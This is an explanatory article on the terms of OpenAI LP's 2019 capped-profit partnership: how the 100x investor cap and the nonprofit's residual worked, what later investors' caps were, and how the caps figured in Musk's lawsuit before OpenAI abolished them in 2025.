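# The terms of OpenAI LP's 2019 capped-profit structure

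## What was OpenAI LP, and why was it created?

OpenAI LP was a Delaware limited partnership through which OpenAI began taking money from investors in 2019. OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT, had started in December 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc. (OpenAI Nonprofit). Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charity's board controlled the new partnership, but people who contributed money or labour could now earn a profit, up to a limit. Any profit above the limits, called the residual, belonged to OpenAI Nonprofit. OpenAI (2019), which announced the partnership on March 11, 2019, called it a "capped-profit" company.

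Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their investment. The caps lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI exchanged capped interests for ordinary stock. Until then, a private contract determined who would profit if OpenAI succeeded, and by how much. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it published a summary of that contract and a few extracts, but not the full text.

### How a limited partnership works

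In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business and is liable for its debts. The limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits, but they do not manage the business and can lose no more than they committed.

Suppose a baker opens a shop as a limited partnership, with herself as general partner, and two friends put in $50,000 each as limited partners. The friends have no say in business decisions such as the price of bread. Under their agreement, the friends get the first $100,000 the shop pays out. After that, the baker takes half and each friend takes a quarter. If the shop pays out $300,000 over its life, each friend gets the original $50,000 back plus another $50,000, and the baker gets $100,000. If the shop fails before paying anything out, each friend loses $50,000.

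The law doesn't require that split. The three could instead have agreed that the friends' share stops once each has received $200,000, and that the baker keeps everything after that. OpenAI did roughly this, with a charity in the baker's place.

A limited partner's rights depend more on contract than a shareholder's do, so she has to read the partnership agreement to know them. Statute and case law supply much of what a shareholder has: usually a vote for the directors, the same claim on profits as every other share of that class, and directors who owe the company and its stockholders loyalty and care. Delaware law gives partners much more freedom to write their own rules. They can decide who gets paid, in what order and up to what amount. They can also reduce or remove the fiduciary duties (legal duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit) that a general partner would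 otherwise owe them.

### What a charity may do with a profit

A nonprofit may make a profit, but it has no owners to distribute the profit to. OpenAI Nonprofit has been exempt from federal tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code since a letter dated November 3, 2016, according to its California registration papers (OpenAI, 2017). Section 501(c)(3) bars a charity from passing its earnings to insiders. The charity may pay reasonable salaries and keep a surplus to spend on its purpose, but if it closes, its remaining assets must go to charitable purposes. A share is a claim on a company's profits and on whatever is left when the company closes. A charity can't offer investors either claim, so it has no shares to sell.

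A charity can, however, own a business that has investors. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) cites a federal appeals court's 2003 decision on St. David's, a hospital charity that had put all its hospital assets into a partnership with a for-profit company. The court was willing to presume that such a partnership mainly serves the charity's purpose if the charity keeps control. So OpenAI Nonprofit had a tax reason to keep control, as well as a reason of principle. A limited partnership suits that need well because the general partner manages the business and the investors agree to stay out of its management.

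### Why OpenAI wanted investors

In the announcement, OpenAI said it created OpenAI LP because it expected to spend billions of dollars in the coming years on cloud computing, attracting and keeping staff, and building supercomputers. It knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much money and still serve its mission.

OpenAI gave a longer account six years later in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a May 15 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. According to the letter, the founders had expected in 2015 to rely on donations, but research then pointed to computing power, or "compute", as the main driver of progress, and the cost of compute rose steeply. By 2018 the board saw a threat to the mission because companies with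 no charitable purpose were spending billions on the same research and OpenAI could not pay engineers competitively.

This is a lawyer's letter, and it relies on hindsight. It states that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier, but nobody on the board had that number in 2018. OpenAI also put the cost of developing GPT-3 in the billions of dollars, which is hard to reconcile with the largest investment it had announced by then, $1 billion from Microsoft.

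Emails from the time are better evidence, though OpenAI (2024) chose which ones to publish during a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor. In July 2017 another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He put the cost at up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run them over the next year. He also thought that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI Nonprofit's revenue in 2017 was about $33 million, according to the tax return described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Donors could perhaps have paid for the extra processors, but the hardware for AGI could cost up to about 300 times that year's revenue. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) also gave $10 billion as the amount the board hoped to attract by changing the organization's form.

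The evidence on pay is a single sentence from an email that Greg Brockman, a co-founder and later OpenAI's chairman, sent to Musk in January 2018: "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." In the same email, he said the people he and Sutskever had been talking to had some appetite for donations and a very large appetite for investments. Fortune (2025) later described Microsoft and other backers similarly, as unwilling to donate billions but willing to invest for a return.

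It is less clear how firm the limit on donations was. Part of the shortfall came from Musk, who had pledged $1 billion, according to OpenAI, and gave about $38 million. He left the board in February 2018. There was also at least a hint that OpenAI could have raised more by remaining a charity. In September 2017, Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, reported that Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic funder and a member of OpenAI Nonprofit's board, disliked the move to a for-profit and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI dropped it. Even a generous gift would probably have fallen far short of $10 billion.

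The founders had first tried other ways to raise money. In 2017 they negotiated with Musk over a for-profit company, and he had one registered that September, but the others refused to give him the control he wanted. They also considered selling digital tokens to the public, but Musk refused to support the sale and the others had begun to doubt the idea themselves. Musk proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, but the staff did not want to work there. By January 2018 Sam Altman, a co-founder who later became chief executive, was working on a way to raise money without a public offering.

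Besides the well-documented need for capital, the founders had personal reasons. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted Brockman's private notes from late 2017 in her January 2026 ruling in Musk's suit (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Under the heading "our plan", Brockman had written that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

### From SummerSafe to the first investors

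On August 31, 2018, Altman emailed Musk a term sheet, a short outline of a proposed investment. Musk did not reply. His money manager, Jared Birchall, read it and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure."

OpenAI formed the partnership less than three weeks later, on September 19, 2018, under the name SummerSafe, L.P. OpenAI admitted this in its April 2025 answer to Musk's complaint. Elsewhere in the same filing it gave the original name as OpenAI L.P., but the specific admission is more likely to be right. The public learned of the partnership on March 11, 2019. By then it had around 100 employees working on AI capabilities, safety and policy.

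After setting up the partnership, OpenAI moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it, according to the ruling on FindLaw. In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI described the transfer more narrowly, as "certain assets". It said OpenAI Nonprofit had received a capped stake in return, in addition to the residual, at a fair market value based on an independent valuation.

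The announcement named two investors, "among others": Khosla Ventures, a Californian venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. It did not say how much either invested. Vinod Khosla has since told Fortune that he invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) and *'He wanted to be CEO'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The investment was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and he sent his own investors a letter apologizing for it.

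Lazarus describes the $50 million as buying 5% of the company, at a time when OpenAI was a nonprofit. The arithmetic is right, but a nonprofit has no ownership stake to sell, so the money must have gone into the partnership. A 5% stake in a capped partnership also doesn't entitle the holder to 5% of all future profits, because the holder's share stops at the cap.

There is only a rough indication of how much Hoffman's foundation invested. In April 2018, Zilis told Musk to expect a first funding round of mostly Hoffman's money, possibly with some from companies. Hoffman was also on OpenAI Nonprofit's board when OpenAI announced the partnership.

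### The chain of entities

People usually call all of the following "OpenAI", and OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would use the name for the partnership. The dates come from OpenAI's 2025 court filing.

- OpenAI Nonprofit (OpenAI, Inc.), the charity at the top, incorporated in Delaware on December 8, 2015.
- OpenAI GP, L.L.C., formed on September 19, 2018, the same day as the partnership. OpenAI Nonprofit owned all of it, and it served as general partner.
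- OpenAI LP, the partnership itself. On January 23, 2023 it became a limited liability company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC.
- Later companies, among them OpenAI, L.L.C. (September 17, 2020), OpenAI Global, LLC (December 28, 2022) and OpenAI Holdings, LLC (March 17, 2023).

The second entry does not match the announcement, in which OpenAI explained that "general partner" in its paperwork meant OpenAI Nonprofit itself. However, the charity reported on its tax return for 2021 that it controlled the partnership "through control of its general partner", and Aprill and colleagues identify that general partner as OpenAI GP. The tax return and the company register are more authoritative, and the blog post reads like a simplification for the public. The difference mattered little for control, since the charity wholly owned OpenAI GP, but it did affect risk somewhat. A general partner is liable for the partnership's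 debts, so having a separate company in that role shields the charity's other assets.

Sources disagree about how the later companies relate to OpenAI LP. In January 2024, Aprill and colleagues described the company in which Microsoft held its stake as a subsidiary majority-owned by OpenAI LP. Gonzalez Rogers called OpenAI Global, which received Microsoft's $10 billion commitment of January 2023, "a replacement vehicle to OpenAI LP". Her description fits the dates better, because OpenAI LP stopped being a partnership that same month. It became a limited liability company, so its governing contract was now called an operating agreement rather than a partnership agreement. The company still exists under its newer name, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California state form, lists it at a San Francisco address.

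### Which documents are public

The 2019 announcement is OpenAI's own summary and includes two extracts from its investor and employee paperwork. One extract is a notice in a purple box that puts the mission before profit, and the other is a provision that keeps OpenAI Nonprofit in control.

The August 2018 term sheet became public as an exhibit when Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. It is the fullest statement of what OpenAI first offered investors, but it predates the partnership, so the final terms may have been different.

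OpenAI Nonprofit's annual tax returns are public, including its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 and later returns. In the 2021 return, as quoted by Aprill and colleagues, the charity said the partnership agreement required the partnership to put charitable purposes ahead of maximizing the other participants' profits, avoid anything that would endanger the tax exemption, and deal with the charity on terms at least as good as those between strangers. This description deserves more weight than a blog post because the charity made it to the tax authority, but it is not the text of the agreement.

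Part of an employee agreement is also public, and so is the contract of a related company, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). The Aestas agreement opens with a notice much like the purple box and is useful for comparison, but it cannot stand in for the 2019 text because OpenAI wrote it four years after the announcement and for a different company.

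The partnership agreement is not among the exhibits from Musk's trial against OpenAI that The Verge listed as released up to May 1, 2026. Testimony continued after that list closed, so a later exhibit could contain it. A dataset of exhibits on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and AI models, includes the two sides' 56-paragraph joint statement of undisputed facts, which covers OpenAI's corporate history. The case ended when the judge accepted the jury's finding that Musk had sued too late and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

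In the purple box, OpenAI referred its investors to section 6.4 of the partnership agreement for more details, but it did not reproduce that section in the announcement.

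## How did the 100x cap on the first investors work?

OpenAI announced in March 2019 that returns for its first round of investors were "capped at 100x their investment". Every investor and employee would have a cap, "negotiated in advance on a per-limited partner basis", and any returns above the caps would go to OpenAI Nonprofit. OpenAI expected the multiple to be lower in later rounds as it made progress.

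The 100x cap applied only to first-round investors, a detail that later accounts often omit. *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes the limit as covering all investors and employees. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round and that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap.

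An investor who puts in *I* dollars at a multiple of *m* can receive at most:

*m* × *I*

For the first round *m* was 100, so Vinod Khosla's $50 million could bring his firm up to $5 billion. Now let *D* be all the profit that the partnership ever pays out, and *C* the sum of every partner's cap. The residual is then:

*D* − *C* if *D* is larger than *C*, and otherwise zero

This formula assumes that the nonprofit waits until every other partner has reached its cap. The announcement could also mean that each partner's excess goes to the nonprofit as soon as that partner reaches its own cap, even if others have not reached theirs. In its April 2025 court filing, OpenAI wrote only that partners could receive returns up to "a certain fixed point", with residual profits flowing to the nonprofit. The two readings differ in timing, but the nonprofit receives the same total once every partner has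 reached its cap.

### What the cap limited

The cap limited the total OpenAI paid a partner over the life of the investment. OpenAI did not say this explicitly, but it set the cap as a multiple of the sum invested and gave no time period, so the cap almost certainly applied to the lifetime total.

The cap limited the total an investor could receive over time, not how much OpenAI LP could earn in a year. An investor with a $1 billion cap could have received all of it in one year or $20 million a year for 50 years. Profit that OpenAI kept and spent on research did not count toward the cap, because no investor had received it.

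The cap did not limit OpenAI's valuation, which is an estimate of what the whole company is worth, usually based on the price of a recent investment. OpenAI could have been worth $1 trillion without having paid investors anything. The cap did make valuations harder to interpret, though. An investor with 5% of an ordinary company's shares has 5% of its value, but a capped 5% stake is worth less if buyers think its share of the profits might exceed the cap. The difference belongs to whoever is entitled to the profits above the cap.

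The published cap also did not grow with time. A return of 100 times the investment works out to about 58% a year over ten years, but only about 17% a year over 30 years. This could have mattered because OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it hoped to work out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI.

### A worked example

Suppose a first-round investor puts in $10 million at 100x, for a cap of $1 billion, and a later investor puts in $100 million at 20x, for a cap of $2 billion. OpenAI Nonprofit is the only other partner and receives whatever is left after both caps are reached. The later investor's terms and the order of payment are invented for this example. The two investors share every payout in proportion to their caps, with $1 going to the first for every $2 to the second, until both caps are reached.

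| Total profit paid out | First-round investor | Later investor | OpenAI Nonprofit | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $200 million (20x) | $400 million (4x) | $0 | 0% |
| $6 billion | $1 billion (100x) | $2 billion (20x) | $3 billion | 50% |
| $60 billion | $1 billion (100x) | $2 billion (20x) | $57 billion | 95% |

At $600 million the nonprofit gets nothing, although both investors have done well. Once payouts pass $3 billion, every further dollar goes to the nonprofit.

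The order of payment matters only when there is too little money to pay every investor up to their cap. If the first-round investor had a right to her full $1 billion before anyone else got paid, she would take the entire $600 million and the later investor would get nothing. The other two rows would stay the same.

### The order of payment reported in 2023

OpenAI did not publish the order of payment in 2019. The earliest detailed account is from January 2023, when Microsoft was about to commit another $10 billion. Fortune (2023) had seen documents about the deal, and Fortune (2023) had relayed figures from Semafor, another news outlet, a day earlier. Together they give roughly this sequence:

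1. "First close partners" get back the money they put in.
2. Microsoft then receives 75% of profits until it has recovered its own investment, which would total $13 billion.
3. After that, Microsoft has a 49% stake, other investors have 49% and OpenAI Nonprofit has 2%.
4. Payments to each group stop at its cap. For Microsoft this was $92 billion.

Fortune could not tell whether the "first close partners" were Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation or some later group. If they were the 2019 investors, they had first claim on the money they had put in, but not on the rest of their 100x. In that case, Khosla Ventures would have recovered its $50 million early, then shared the investors' 49% with others while it waited for the remaining $4.95 billion.

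Microsoft looked likely to wait a long time to recover its $13 billion. With a 75% share, it would need OpenAI to earn $17.3 billion in profit, and OpenAI was projecting a loss of more than $508 million for 2022. The documents also described a deal still under negotiation nearly four years after the announcement, so they are weak evidence of what the first investors agreed to in 2019.

### Did the 100x include the original investment?

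No public account of the first round makes clear whether the 100x cap includes the return of the original investment. An investor who put in $10 million might receive up to $1 billion in total, or up to $1 billion in profit plus the original $10 million.

Microsoft's deal hints that investors could get their principal back on top of the cap. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023), Microsoft was to get $92 billion in profits and its $13 billion investment back. But The Decoder was summarizing Fortune, which had reported only that Microsoft could make as much as $92 billion from its investment. That figure could either include or exclude the principal. OpenAI also negotiated each partner's cap separately, so Microsoft's terms may differ from the first round's.

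Whether principal is returned on top of the cap makes little difference to the first investors, because it would raise a 100x cap by only 1%. It matters more at lower multiples. For Microsoft, adding $13 billion of principal to a $92 billion cap would raise the total by 14%.

### Did the proceeds of a sale count?

An investor could also make money by selling her stake. Fortune pointed out that a market in existing stakes might give venture investors a return sooner than OpenAI's profits would. No published source explains whether the proceeds from a sale counted towards the seller's cap, and the answer could have affected how much was left for the nonprofit.

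One possibility is that the cap stayed with the stake. Suppose the first-round investor in the example has received $200 million and then sells. The buyer could receive at most $800 million more, and would be foolish to pay more than that for the stake. The seller could not end up with more than $1 billion, so the sale price would not need to count toward the cap.

The other possibility is that the buyer got a new cap based on what he paid. If he paid $500 million with a cap of ten times that, OpenAI could owe him up to $5 billion on a stake originally capped at $1 billion. The extra, up to $4 billion, would come out of the residual.

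The 2023 reports do not resolve this. Fortune wrote that venture capitalists who bought employees' shares that winter could receive up to $150 billion, which might suggest that OpenAI gave the buyers their own caps. But The Decoder gave the same figure for the other venture capitalists in general.

### The nonprofit's two interests

Besides the residual, OpenAI Nonprofit held the capped stake it received in 2019 in exchange for the assets it moved into the partnership. OpenAI told California's attorney general in a letter that the two together made up the main part of the charity's assets.

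The nonprofit's capped stake gave it more money if OpenAI was a moderate success, but didn't change its total if OpenAI paid out enough for everyone to reach their caps. If the nonprofit in the earlier example also has a stake capped at $1 billion, and shares in payouts alongside the investors, it gets $150 million instead of nothing when total payouts are $600 million. When they are $6 billion, it gets $1 billion from the capped stake and $2 billion from the residual. This is the same $3 billion as before, because the two investors still get only $3 billion between them.

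This affects how much weight to put on the independent valuation behind the exchange. The letter does not give the appraiser's name, the appraised value, or the cap on the stake. OpenAI's lawyers were answering a petition against their client, so they had reason to describe the exchange favourably. If the appraisal was too low, the charity lost money to investors and employees in the moderate outcomes. In the very large outcomes, the residual would have made up the difference.

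The public evidence on the size of the charity's interest comes from its tax returns. Aprill and colleagues noticed that OpenAI Nonprofit had not reported the company in which Microsoft held its stake as a "controlled entity". Under section 512(b)(13) of the tax code, a charity controls an entity if it owns more than 50% of it, directly or through other entities. They concluded that OpenAI Nonprofit's interest was 50% or less, and that its exact share was unknown.

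That company was one level below the partnership, and Microsoft owned part of it. Aprill and colleagues put Microsoft's share at 49% in January 2024. The partnership held the other 51%, so the charity could have had a right to almost all of the partnership's profits but only about half of the company's. A later tax return is harder to explain this way because, according to Transformer, OpenAI reported having no controlled entities. Rose Chan Loui, one of Aprill's co-authors, told Transformer that this probably meant the nonprofit had a right to no more than half of future profits. Half of the $157 billion valuation OpenAI had just received would be $78.5 billion.

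The inference gives only an upper limit. The 2% in Semafor's report would be consistent with it. That 2% may be the capped stake, since a residual pays nothing until investors have reached their caps, but this is a guess. Transformer found that even valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit's interest was worth closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

A residual also has no fixed percentage. In the table above, the nonprofit's share is 0%, 50% or 95%, depending on how much the partnership pays out. Any single figure on a tax form therefore depends on a convention, such as using the split of profits that year or the estimated value of each claim. So even with a reported share of "50 percent or less", OpenAI Nonprofit could have received more than half of the profits from a hugely successful OpenAI.

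The figure also did not affect who controlled the partnership. OpenAI Nonprofit owned the general partner, so it would have had control whether its interest was 2% or 90%.

### Was 100x too high to matter?

When OpenAI announced the cap, some journalists thought it was not a real limit. TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after receiving $1 billion, and suggested that people could reasonably call the structure limited "in name only". It argued that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have achieved many of the same goals while still allowing huge returns. Vice wrote that OpenAI now existed partly to enrich venture capitalists, subject only to "extremely modest" caps.

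In its announcement, OpenAI justified the multiple as "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and predicted that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. A few months later, it told Kahn that AGI, if OpenAI ever created it, was certain to be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity.

The argument that risk justified the 100x cap holds up fairly well. Suppose an investor expects either to lose everything or to reach her cap. To break even on average, she needs a 1% chance of success at 100x, 5% at 20x, and 10% at 10x. If she instead wants an average return of 20% a year for ten years, her money has to grow about 6.2 times on average, which requires a 6% chance of success at 100x, 31% at 20x, and 62% at 10x.

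Few people in 2019 would have given OpenAI a 31% chance of a twentyfold return. It had no product for sale and was not planning one. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, Brian Merchant quotes Altman telling an audience that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue". Altman said he had made investors a "soft promise" that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, he told them he meant it.

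This calculation is somewhat too favorable to OpenAI, because real investments can return anything between nothing and the maximum. If the first investors thought a return above 20x was very unlikely, a 20x cap would have cost them almost nothing, and they would probably have accepted it. But if they thought such a return was likely enough to bargain over, the 100x cap was a real concession too, because they were giving up any return above it. None of the accounts of the first round describe the bargaining, so it is unclear who proposed the 100x cap or whether anyone tried for a lower one.

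OpenAI's answer about AGI is weaker because it doesn't cover the case in which OpenAI becomes very profitable without building AGI. Altman had considered that case when he sent Musk the term sheet. According to The Verge, he wrote that he did not expect to take any equity but might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building "something valuable" other than AGI.

If Khosla's firm had kept its initial 5% of all payouts, it would have reached its $5 billion limit once OpenAI had paid out $100 billion, and the cap would have taken nothing from it before then. New investors normally reduce the share of earlier ones, and at a 2.5% share the threshold would have been $200 billion. At a 5% share, the threshold would have been $20 billion with a 20x cap and $10 billion with a 10x cap.

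TechCrunch was therefore right about most outcomes a start-up can reasonably hope for. As long as lifetime payouts stayed below about $100 billion, the cap would not have affected the first investors, and they had the same reasons to press for profit as any other shareholders. Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, reacted similarly to the 2018 term sheet. He thought it would be hard to argue that investors were not "very focused on ROI" (return on investment).

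But the 100x cap would probably have cost the first investors a great deal if it had stayed in place. OpenAI was valued at $1 billion in its first round. By spring 2026 it was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the Musk trial. An undiluted 5% of that would be almost $43 billion, more than eight times Khosla's limit. The limit would have reduced his firm's return unless its share had shrunk below 0.6%. This is only a rough test, since a valuation is not a payout and OpenAI had already replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock.

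When OpenAI's lawyer cross-examined Musk in 2026, Musk testified that the 2019 and 2021 investments had not been a problem because the returns were capped, according to The Mendocino Voice. This answer helped his case by placing the wrongdoing after 2021, since OpenAI was arguing that he had sued too late.

OpenAI's prediction of "orders of magnitude more value" is harder to test, partly because value is not the same as profit. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote of value "monetary or otherwise". If it gave away a medical discovery, it might create enormous value and add nothing to the residual. OpenAI could have been right that its work would be worth far more than it owed investors, even if the nonprofit received no money from the residual.

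Although the first investors' 100x multiple attracted the criticism, the nonprofit's chances of ever receiving the residual depended much more on the terms OpenAI gave later investors who put in billions. If OpenAI had raised the $10 billion its board hoped for in 2018 entirely at 100x, it would have owed investors up to $1 trillion before the nonprofit received any residual, so the lower multiples it expected for later rounds mattered a great deal. The caps Fortune reported in 2023, $92 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for venture capitalists, total $242 billion. Khosla's $5 billion cap is about 2% of that.

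## What caps applied to later investors, and how did the caps end?

In 2019 OpenAI predicted, but did not promise, that later investors would get lower multiples. The announcement did not rule out giving a later investor 100x or more. According to Kahn four months later, OpenAI's position was that later investors would have different caps, which could have meant higher or lower ones.

### Why a lower multiple can be just as generous

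The expected fall in the multiple would not necessarily make the cap stricter. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a company valued at $1 billion and gets 1% of all payouts, with a cap of 100x. She reaches her limit of $1 billion once the company has paid out $100 billion in total. Some years later the company is worth $20 billion, and a new investor has to put in $200 million to get 1%. With a cap of 5x, he also reaches a limit of $1 billion when total payouts reach $100 billion. The two stakes therefore cost the nonprofit the same amount, even though the multiple has fallen by 95%.

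As long as nobody's share shrinks, a cap starts to bind when the total payout reaches the valuation times the multiple. At a $20 billion valuation, a 9x cap binds at $180 billion, so it is looser than the first round's 100x cap.

The same arithmetic became awkward as OpenAI grew. By April 2025 its valuation was $300 billion, according to *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter in which former employees, law professors and AI researchers asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block a planned restructuring. For someone investing at that valuation, a cap that took effect at $100 billion would have returned only a third of their money. A 3x cap would have taken effect at $900 billion, which would have suited neither side, because the nonprofit would have had to wait for profits that few companies in history have made, and the investor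 could at best have tripled their money on a risky bet.

### The evidence for later caps

OpenAI never published a list of its caps. The available information comes from scattered statements and press reports. In 2023, The Economist and the technology news site The Information reported that the caps were due to rise.

| Date | Whose cap | Reported terms | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Investors in future rounds | Expected to be below 100x | Published by OpenAI |
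| 2021 | New investors, apparently | "Single digits" | Reported remark by Altman |
| January 2023 | Microsoft | $92 billion on $13 billion, about 7x | Reported by Fortune from deal documents |
| January 2023 | Venture capitalists, as a group | $150 billion; multiple unknown | Reported by Fortune |
| January 2023 | All investors | None, because a new investment removed the caps | Alleged by Musk |
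| May 2023 | All investors and employees | Capped; no figure | Testified by Altman |
| 2023 | First-round investors, possibly others | To rise 20% a year from 2025 | Reported by The Information and The Economist |
| October 2025 | All investors | None | Published by OpenAI |

Altman's 2021 remark is weaker evidence than its frequent repetition suggests, because it is usually quoted only as "single digits now", without the question he was answering. He probably meant the cap that OpenAI was then offering to new investors. That is the more natural reading, and it fits the one later multiple that can be calculated, about 7x. But he could have meant how much room was left under the original cap. If OpenAI's value had grown twentyfold since the first round, a first-round stake that originally cost $1 would now cost $20 and could still pay out no more than $100, so someone buying it at the new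 price could make at most 5x.

Republic World's *OpenAI Files Reveal Power Struggles, Investor Pressure, and Broken Promises* (2025) claims that OpenAI lowered its cap on returns from 100x to 20x, and then to single digits. The outlet had asked ChatGPT to summarize a website by two watchdog groups and printed the answer, so the 20x step should not count as a fact without better support.

The venture capitalists' caps are hard to determine partly because many of these investors did not buy from OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's venture investors had bought through tender offers, in which outsiders offer to buy stakes from existing holders. It included Khosla Ventures in that group, but this account is incomplete because Khosla had invested in 2019. The Information reported in 2023 that investors in one such sale bought employees' profit units at a price that valued OpenAI at about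 $27 billion, but those buyers' caps are unknown.

### The reported 20 percent annual rise

The Economist attributed the annual increase to a "rule change". It described the cap as 100 times the investment, so the change covered at least the first-round investors. It is unclear whether the change also covered people with lower multiples, and whether The Economist had its own source or relied on The Information. OpenAI is not known to have confirmed the change.

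Neither report makes clear whether the increase would compound. A 20% annual increase usually means that each increase builds on the last, but a contract could instead add 20% of the original cap each year.

| | At the start | After five increases | After ten increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 100x | 249x | 619x |
| Simple | 100x | 200x | 300x |

The $5 billion cap on returns from Vinod Khosla's $50 million investment would have risen to $15 billion after ten years of simple increases, or $31 billion with compounding.

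The money would have come from OpenAI Nonprofit. In the earlier example of two investors whose caps totalled $3 billion, the nonprofit received half of a $6 billion payout. If both caps compounded for ten years before OpenAI paid anything, they would total $18.6 billion, and the nonprofit would get nothing from the same $6 billion. It would get $41.4 billion of a $60 billion payout, instead of $57 billion.

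Over a long period, a compounding cap might never bind. An investor below her cap stays below it unless her total receipts grow by more than 20% a year, and very few companies keep up that pace for decades. This is a large change from the 2019 terms, under which waiting reduced the annual return an investor could earn. A milder possibility is that only the unpaid part of the cap grew, like interest on a debt. In that case, OpenAI could have limited the increase by paying investors early.

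The increase was due to start in 2025, and OpenAI abolished the caps that October, so a 100x cap could have reached 120x at most. The change still mattered to the nonprofit because it would have lowered the value of the residual just before the nonprofit exchanged it for stock.

### Who could change a cap

A cap was a term of an investor's contract, so OpenAI would normally have needed the investor's agreement to lower it. Raising a cap was easier, because the investor had no reason to object and the cost fell on OpenAI Nonprofit, which controlled OpenAI's side of the contract. If the nonprofit's board was willing to give up part of the residual, nobody else inside OpenAI could stop it.

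According to *Not for Private Gain*, OpenAI allowed only a minority of the board to hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote when the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, "including any decisions about making payouts to investors and employees". Raising a cap surely creates such a conflict, although OpenAI's example was payouts. The rule didn't give outsiders any say. It is not known who voted on the change reported in 2023, or whether the full partnership agreement required any further consent.

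The law also limited the board's power to raise the caps. *Not for Private Gain* cites *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision that gives those who control a charity with a specific purpose a special duty to protect its assets. The residual was one of those assets, so the directors could not simply give it away, and the attorney general could go to court if they did. An increase could still be lawful, but the board needed a reason, such as a reasonable judgment that a smaller share of a better-funded company was worth more to the charity.

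### Did the 2023 investment remove the caps?

Musk argued in his lawsuit that the $10 billion investment of 2023 removed the profit caps, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He contended that the breach of charitable trust was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until then. He had three years to bring that claim and sued in August 2024, so he was too late if the breach had occurred when OpenAI created the partnership in 2019.

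OpenAI reportedly argued that Musk's time to sue had run out, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and OpenAI had set up the for-profit in 2019. It won on that ground, and the jury never considered whether the caps had survived the 2023 investment.

The other evidence is strongly against Musk's version. The deal documents Fortune saw in January 2023 gave the new investment a cap. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "profit for investors and employees is capped by binding legal commitments", as *Not for Private Gain* quotes him. Two years later, in their letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the capped-profit company "remains in place today". OpenAI also abolished the caps in 2025, which it could not have done if it had already abolished them in 2023.

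The narrower claim that the caps stopped being much of a limit in 2023 would have been easier to defend. The reported 20% annual increase dates from that year, and it is consistent with Altman's testimony because a rising cap is still a cap. Musk moved towards this position on the witness stand. He had testified that OpenAI was not in violation as long as it capped investors' profits. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed him on this, Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). He added that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was really a for-profit.

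That answer didn't fit easily with Musk's timeline, because the highest multiple OpenAI is known to have agreed to was the first round's 100x, which it announced in 2019. He could have replied that dollars matter more than multiples, and that the amounts reported in 2023 were far larger than anything the first investors could receive. But NPR's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of trying to 'have your cake'* (2026) reported that, in describing his reaction at the time, he recalled texting Altman "What the hell is going on?" and objected that OpenAI had in effect become a for-profit with a $20 billion valuation. That objection didn't address how much investors could receive, since a capped company can also have a $20 billion valuation.

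### New investors ask for ordinary stock

By late 2024 OpenAI was raising money from investors who wanted its structure to change. In the May 2025 letter, its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because OpenAI could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Those who did invest had made their money conditional on near-term changes to the structure.

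The lawyers had an interest in making the change look necessary, and Bloomberg had reported that investors offered more money than OpenAI was seeking in the October 2024 round. Both accounts could be true, since some funds may have refused on principle while others competed to invest. A round can also fill up because investors expect the terms to improve.

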